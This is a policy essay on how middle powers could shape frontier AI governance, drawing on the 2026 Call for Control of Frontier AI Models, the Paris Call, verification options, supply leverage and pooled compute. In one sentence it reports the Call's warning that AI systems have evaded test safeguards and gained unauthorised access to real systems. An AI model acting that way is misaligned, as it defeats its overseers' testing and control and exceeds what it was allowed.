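Few middle powers could enforce a limit on AI at home today. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, as they stood on 30 July 2026, for four kinds of provision: duties to assess serious risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions of at least three kinds. Eleven have all four, but only five have more than one provision of each kind. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI.

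The prohibitions cover what people do with a system almost four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models have the power to act on their findings. A slowdown agreement would need officials with the power to act before anyone is hurt, for example by stopping a training run in a local data centre. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close gaps in their own law before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit.

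Such a law would be easy to write, but cloud companies might respond by building elsewhere, and it might have little effect on frontier AI development. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that middle powers cannot constrain American developers through domestic regulation and should instead govern how people use AI. His argument is convincing for a European law on how a Californian company trains its models, but less so for a law on data centres in the country that passes it, because that country's inspectors can enter them.

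### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments with little influence of their own can ask for a seat together. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal. Its 22 first signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the Netherlands. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they warn that AI systems have recently evaded test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests:

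- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust.
- UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

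The proposed institution could one day help run a slowdown, but the leaders do not ask for a limit on training or say what states should do once they convene. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list. Japan, South Korea and India were also missing, so the group included the country that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines but not the main producers of memory. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call and urged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

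Nine more countries signed soon afterwards. In late October, Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting of leaders from 31 countries. Experts from interested states will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete suggestion, a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he modelled it on international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes.

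Wong's pilot would fill a gap, because Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the jurisdictions they studied. It could also help the United States and China, whose incident channel still lacks a public definition of a serious incident. If 30 countries had spent a year testing a definition, the two powers could adopt it without either appearing to give in to the other.

France took up the subject on 9 November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the September appeal among the efforts it builds on and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their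 models, but that the announcement included no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Critics have said much the same about the September appeal. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Even Norway, one of the two sponsors, has urged the EU to concentrate on concrete results (Teraz.sk (2026), *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI*). Supporters can reply that a voluntary group is quick to set up and that its members get to know one another before a crisis. Many leaders have signed because signing requires almost nothing of them, but for the same reason it gives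 them little influence. The group will probably get a seat in the negotiations only if it has something the United States and China need.

### Inspectors, laboratories and test sites

A middle power could help with verification. If American and Chinese evaluators disagreed about a model, one of its laboratories could rerun the tests. It could also host the site where engineers from both sides try to defeat each other's monitoring equipment, or the jointly checked data centre that some verification plans require. The United States and China would still make the decisions, but with evidence that neither had produced alone.

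Middle powers have previously helped develop ways to verify arms control. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, disarmament negotiators set up a group of seismologists to study how to detect underground nuclear tests. The group practised exchanging seismic data for years, and diplomats could draw on its work when they negotiated the 1996 test-ban treaty. From 2007, British and Norwegian researchers studied how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning its design. They ran an exercise in which Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, and they built a device that gave only a yes-or-no result. The sealed computers proposed for AI inspections would work on the same principle.

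In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), British and Norwegian ministers agreed to deepen their cooperation on compute, defence, security and international governance, and to share methods for testing models between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. Britain has also offered its institute's expertise to other countries and wants AI to be prominent when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan has promoted its own safety institute. Finland and Estonia have called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary has asked for a team of independent evaluators who already have security clearance, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

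None of these governments has publicly offered to inspect an American or Chinese data centre under a slowdown, and they would need many more specialists to do it. In the earlier example of a disputed model, the joint team needed 400 unseen tasks, each equivalent to a month of research. If one expert had to complete each task to confirm that it was fair, a team of 50 would need eight months, so the work would have to begin long before any dispute.

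If a middle power offers to supply neutral inspectors, the most likely obstacle is that the United States and China prefer their own. Beijing might also refuse to treat Britain or Norway as neutral, since both are NATO members. Pairing a laboratory that Washington trusts with one that Beijing trusts could help. Another problem is that inspectors from a country with its own frontier AI programme could learn things useful to that programme.

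### Withholding machines, memory or minerals

A supplier could withhold what AI companies need until it got a vote on the rules or better access to models. The Dutch government could hold back lithography machines, and South Korea could hold back high-bandwidth memory. Brookings lists other goods that the American industry buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea, including optics, wafers and measuring equipment. But it argues that these countries should not use them as leverage, because a threat would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

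Washington could retaliate with new licence conditions on AI chips, stricter rules in cloud contracts, trade measures against semiconductors and pressure through security relationships, according to Brookings. American export law also applies to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Dutch and Japanese governments do not fully control their countries' exports of it.

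Middle powers' threats, if carried out, would also take effect much more slowly than Washington's. When a supplier stops shipping lithography machines, existing factories and data centres keep running, so American companies might not feel the shortage for a year or more. Washington could repeat its June suspension within hours. A memory embargo would work faster than one on machines, but the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory and would gain customers. Minerals give most of the countries that mine them even less leverage, because the ore usually has to be refined, and China leads in refining nearly all strategic minerals.

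Suppliers would have a better opportunity in talks on limiting chips, where they could ask for a vote on supply rules in return for enforcing them. Asking for a vote is less provocative than an embargo because it takes nothing away from anyone. This approach fails if the suppliers negotiate separately, because Washington could offer one a good deal and use it to press the others. They would need to agree on their conditions before the talks began.

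### Access by contract or treaty

A country that cannot build frontier models can try to make its access to foreign ones more secure. A government or large company could ask a developer for advance notice of any suspension, continued use of an older model, refunds, and help moving to another supplier. These terms are easiest to get while companies are competing for customers.

A contract cannot protect the buyer from an export order, because the developer has to obey its own country's law. Only the American government could promise its allies the same access as American companies, or limit its own power to suspend a model, which it might use under a wide agreement. In return, it would probably ask allies to help with export controls or to distance themselves from China. A later president could still break the promise.

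Buyers of frontier AI should keep a fallback. Suppose a health service gains €1 billion a year from a frontier model and faces a 10% annual chance of losing it for three months. Without a replacement, its expected loss is €25 million a year. If an open-weight model could do nine-tenths of the work, the expected loss would fall to €2.5 million, which would justify spending up to €22.5 million a year on keeping the spare model ready. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fallback can be worth paying for even if a cut-off is unlikely. The calculation holds only if the spare system is tested, because otherwise staff may discover during the emergency that their software works only with the original model.

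### Pooled compute and shared models

Middle powers could also build models together. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share expensive things such as large training runs, testing and data centres, while each keeps control of its own applications. It recommends focusing on AI for critical and regulated uses, such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. Governments would support this by committing to buy from one another's companies.

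Japan has a large project of this kind. Noetra is developing models for robots and industry, with investment from 44 companies and organisations. South Korea funds competing groups of companies to build general models. Its science ministry says the country produced eight of the notable models on Epoch AI's list for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Europe, the French presidency announced a public-private research initiative called EFAI on 2 December, the same day as the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

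Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each did the work of four H100s, the cluster would equal 110,000 H100s. With the assumptions used earlier for hidden clusters, it could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in

5 × 10^26 / (110,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.14 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 132 days. Japan could thus repeat a frontier training run from 2025, though Washington would still control its supply of chips. The same cluster would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over six hours. A shared training programme would therefore be valuable under Plan A, which lets every country train up to the ceiling, but would be almost entirely illegal under the MIRI draft.

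Money is the largest obstacle. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public funding and a target of at least €20 billion from private investors. The total, about $35 billion, is 5% of what five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Brookings blames Europe's weak position on rivalry between its countries over who will host the machines and whose company will lead. A joint programme could fail after years of the same arguments.

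### Ties to both powers

Australia and Singapore keep open the option of working with either the United States or China, as their dealings with both in November showed. A government with ties to both powers can buy from either, learn what worries each, and carry proposals between them if official talks break down. But it has to run separate systems for sensitive work and reassure each power that its secrets are safe from the other.

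Washington may make it harder for middle powers to keep AI ties with both the US and China. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that tells partners that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's WAICO, but the wording could also cover a project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, countries with ties to both powers might have to give one set up at short notice. The choice would be especially hard for countries that host an American military base or sell a lot to China.

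### Adapting the economy whoever leads

A country can also benefit from AI it did not build. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A government might retrain workers, replace old software, change rules that assume a human does every task, and help small companies try new tools.

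How much a country gains from AI depends on who keeps the profits. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy, AI companies keep 20% of it, and the rest is spread in proportion to the size of each economy. About three-quarters of the world economy is outside the United States, so roughly $6 trillion would go to other countries. If AI companies kept 70%, other countries would get only $2.25 trillion. Other countries would tend to get more if AI suppliers competed with each other, and if those countries had things that AI needs to be useful, such as factories, skilled workers and trusted brands.

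Adoption would also matter more during a slowdown. If every country's models stopped at the same ceiling, the main remaining difference would be how well people used them. Adoption could still fail if a government bought tools its staff did not use, or automated jobs before it had a plan for the people who held them.

### Adoption, capacity or a bargain with Washington

Governments have limited money and attention, and analysts disagree about which of these choices should come first. The main objection to Leicht and Ball's answer is that the countries that adopt American AI fastest have the most to lose from another suspension. Their supporters could reply that avoiding AI is no protection, because foreign competitors and criminals will use it anyway, and that companies that have reorganised their work around one model can often switch to another. This reply is good while several suppliers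 compete, but it would be much weaker if a closed deal left a country with only one supplier.

Brookings would accept higher costs to avoid that position. It wants middle powers to have enough capacity to preserve some choice, without trying to match the United States or China. It estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, but existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. Cheap Chinese models also weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Brookings responds that the group could adapt open models where this was secure, and save its money for sectors where a foreign operator would be unacceptable. That seems achievable on a smaller budget, though it would keep hospitals and power grids running but give the group little influence over frontier AI.

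A more ambitious strategy assumes that American companies will build superintelligence and leave other countries with almost no economic or military power. First, while Washington still needs allies to stay ahead of China, middle powers would trade their chips, equipment and diplomatic support for equal commercial terms and comparable access to AI for their armed forces. To make the demand credible, they would be willing to turn to China if Washington refused. Then, if the United States still seemed likely to dominate everyone, they would demand a slowdown and, later, that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to attack or subjugate other countries.

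Few American allies could credibly threaten to change sides, because they depend on American troops, intelligence and weapons. The bargain could also make a slowdown less likely, since it rewards allies for helping one side win the race. A defender of the bargain could reply that allies have options short of changing sides, such as delaying a new export control or declining to join a project. They could also offer to help enforce a limit in the same ways they now offer to help one side compete.

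The plan to bind the United States is harder to defend. The AI would not bind American leaders if they could retrain it, replace it or destroy its data centres. If they could do none of these, they would have permanently handed part of their military power to a machine. Other countries would also have to judge whether American soldiers and other AI systems could defeat the AI, and inspecting data centres could not settle that. Supporters answer that Washington would give up only the ability to conquer countries it does not want to conquer, and that the transfer could be gradual. Even so, no president is likely to accept the plan soon. Middle powers could more realistically demand that Washington publish the rules its military AI systems follow, including any on international law.

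These strategies depend on different forecasts. Leicht and Ball's works best if foreign companies keep selling AI to everyone, while Brookings' works best if governments sometimes interrupt those sales. The two-stage plan makes most sense if one country is about to become overwhelmingly powerful. A government that doesn't know which forecast is right should probably spend most on adoption, which helps in all three cases, and also pay for a tested fallback. It should settle any bargain over access early, because its chips and diplomatic support may be worth less to Washington once the American lead has grown.

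### A sequence for South Korea

South Korea is a useful example because it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, builds its own models, relies on the United States for defence, and trades heavily with China.

South Korea could start now by passing a law that lets officials count the AI chips in the country's data centres and suspend a training run. Its AI Safety Institute could join Wong's incident pilot and prepare evaluation tasks with Britain, Norway and Japan. Public services could keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, and ministries could ask for notice periods in their contracts with foreign developers. Seoul could also agree privately with the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan on what they would want in return for enforcing limits on chips. None of these steps depends on a slowdown, and most would be useful without one.

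When Washington and Beijing begin talks on limits, the four suppliers should present their conditions together: a cap on training as well as releases, a vote on supply rules, and guaranteed access to permitted models. South Korea could offer a test site at the same time. It should avoid buying large numbers of chips before the limits begin, because if many countries did so, inspectors would start with an inaccurate count and large stocks would remain outside the system.

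Once there is a draft agreement, South Korea should check who can cut off its access, on what grounds and with how much notice. A limit on chip production would hurt the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, so South Korea would need compensation or a gradual schedule. If the draft gave it no vote, it could still accept a cap on training in return for observer status now and a vote after two years. Refusing might protect its principles but lose the safety benefit of a slowdown. It should reject a deal that limited only the release of models, unless Korean evaluators could examine the stronger models that American and Chinese companies kept for internal use.

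If the deal failed, South Korea should expect the leaders to guard their newest models closely. It would switch essential services to the reserve model where necessary and ask Washington for early access to cyber-defence tools. It could resume training models with Japan, preferably in declared data centres so that neither power thought the project was secret. It should keep the inspectors and evaluators in their jobs, because hiring and training replacements could take years and the two powers might negotiate again after the next serious accident.
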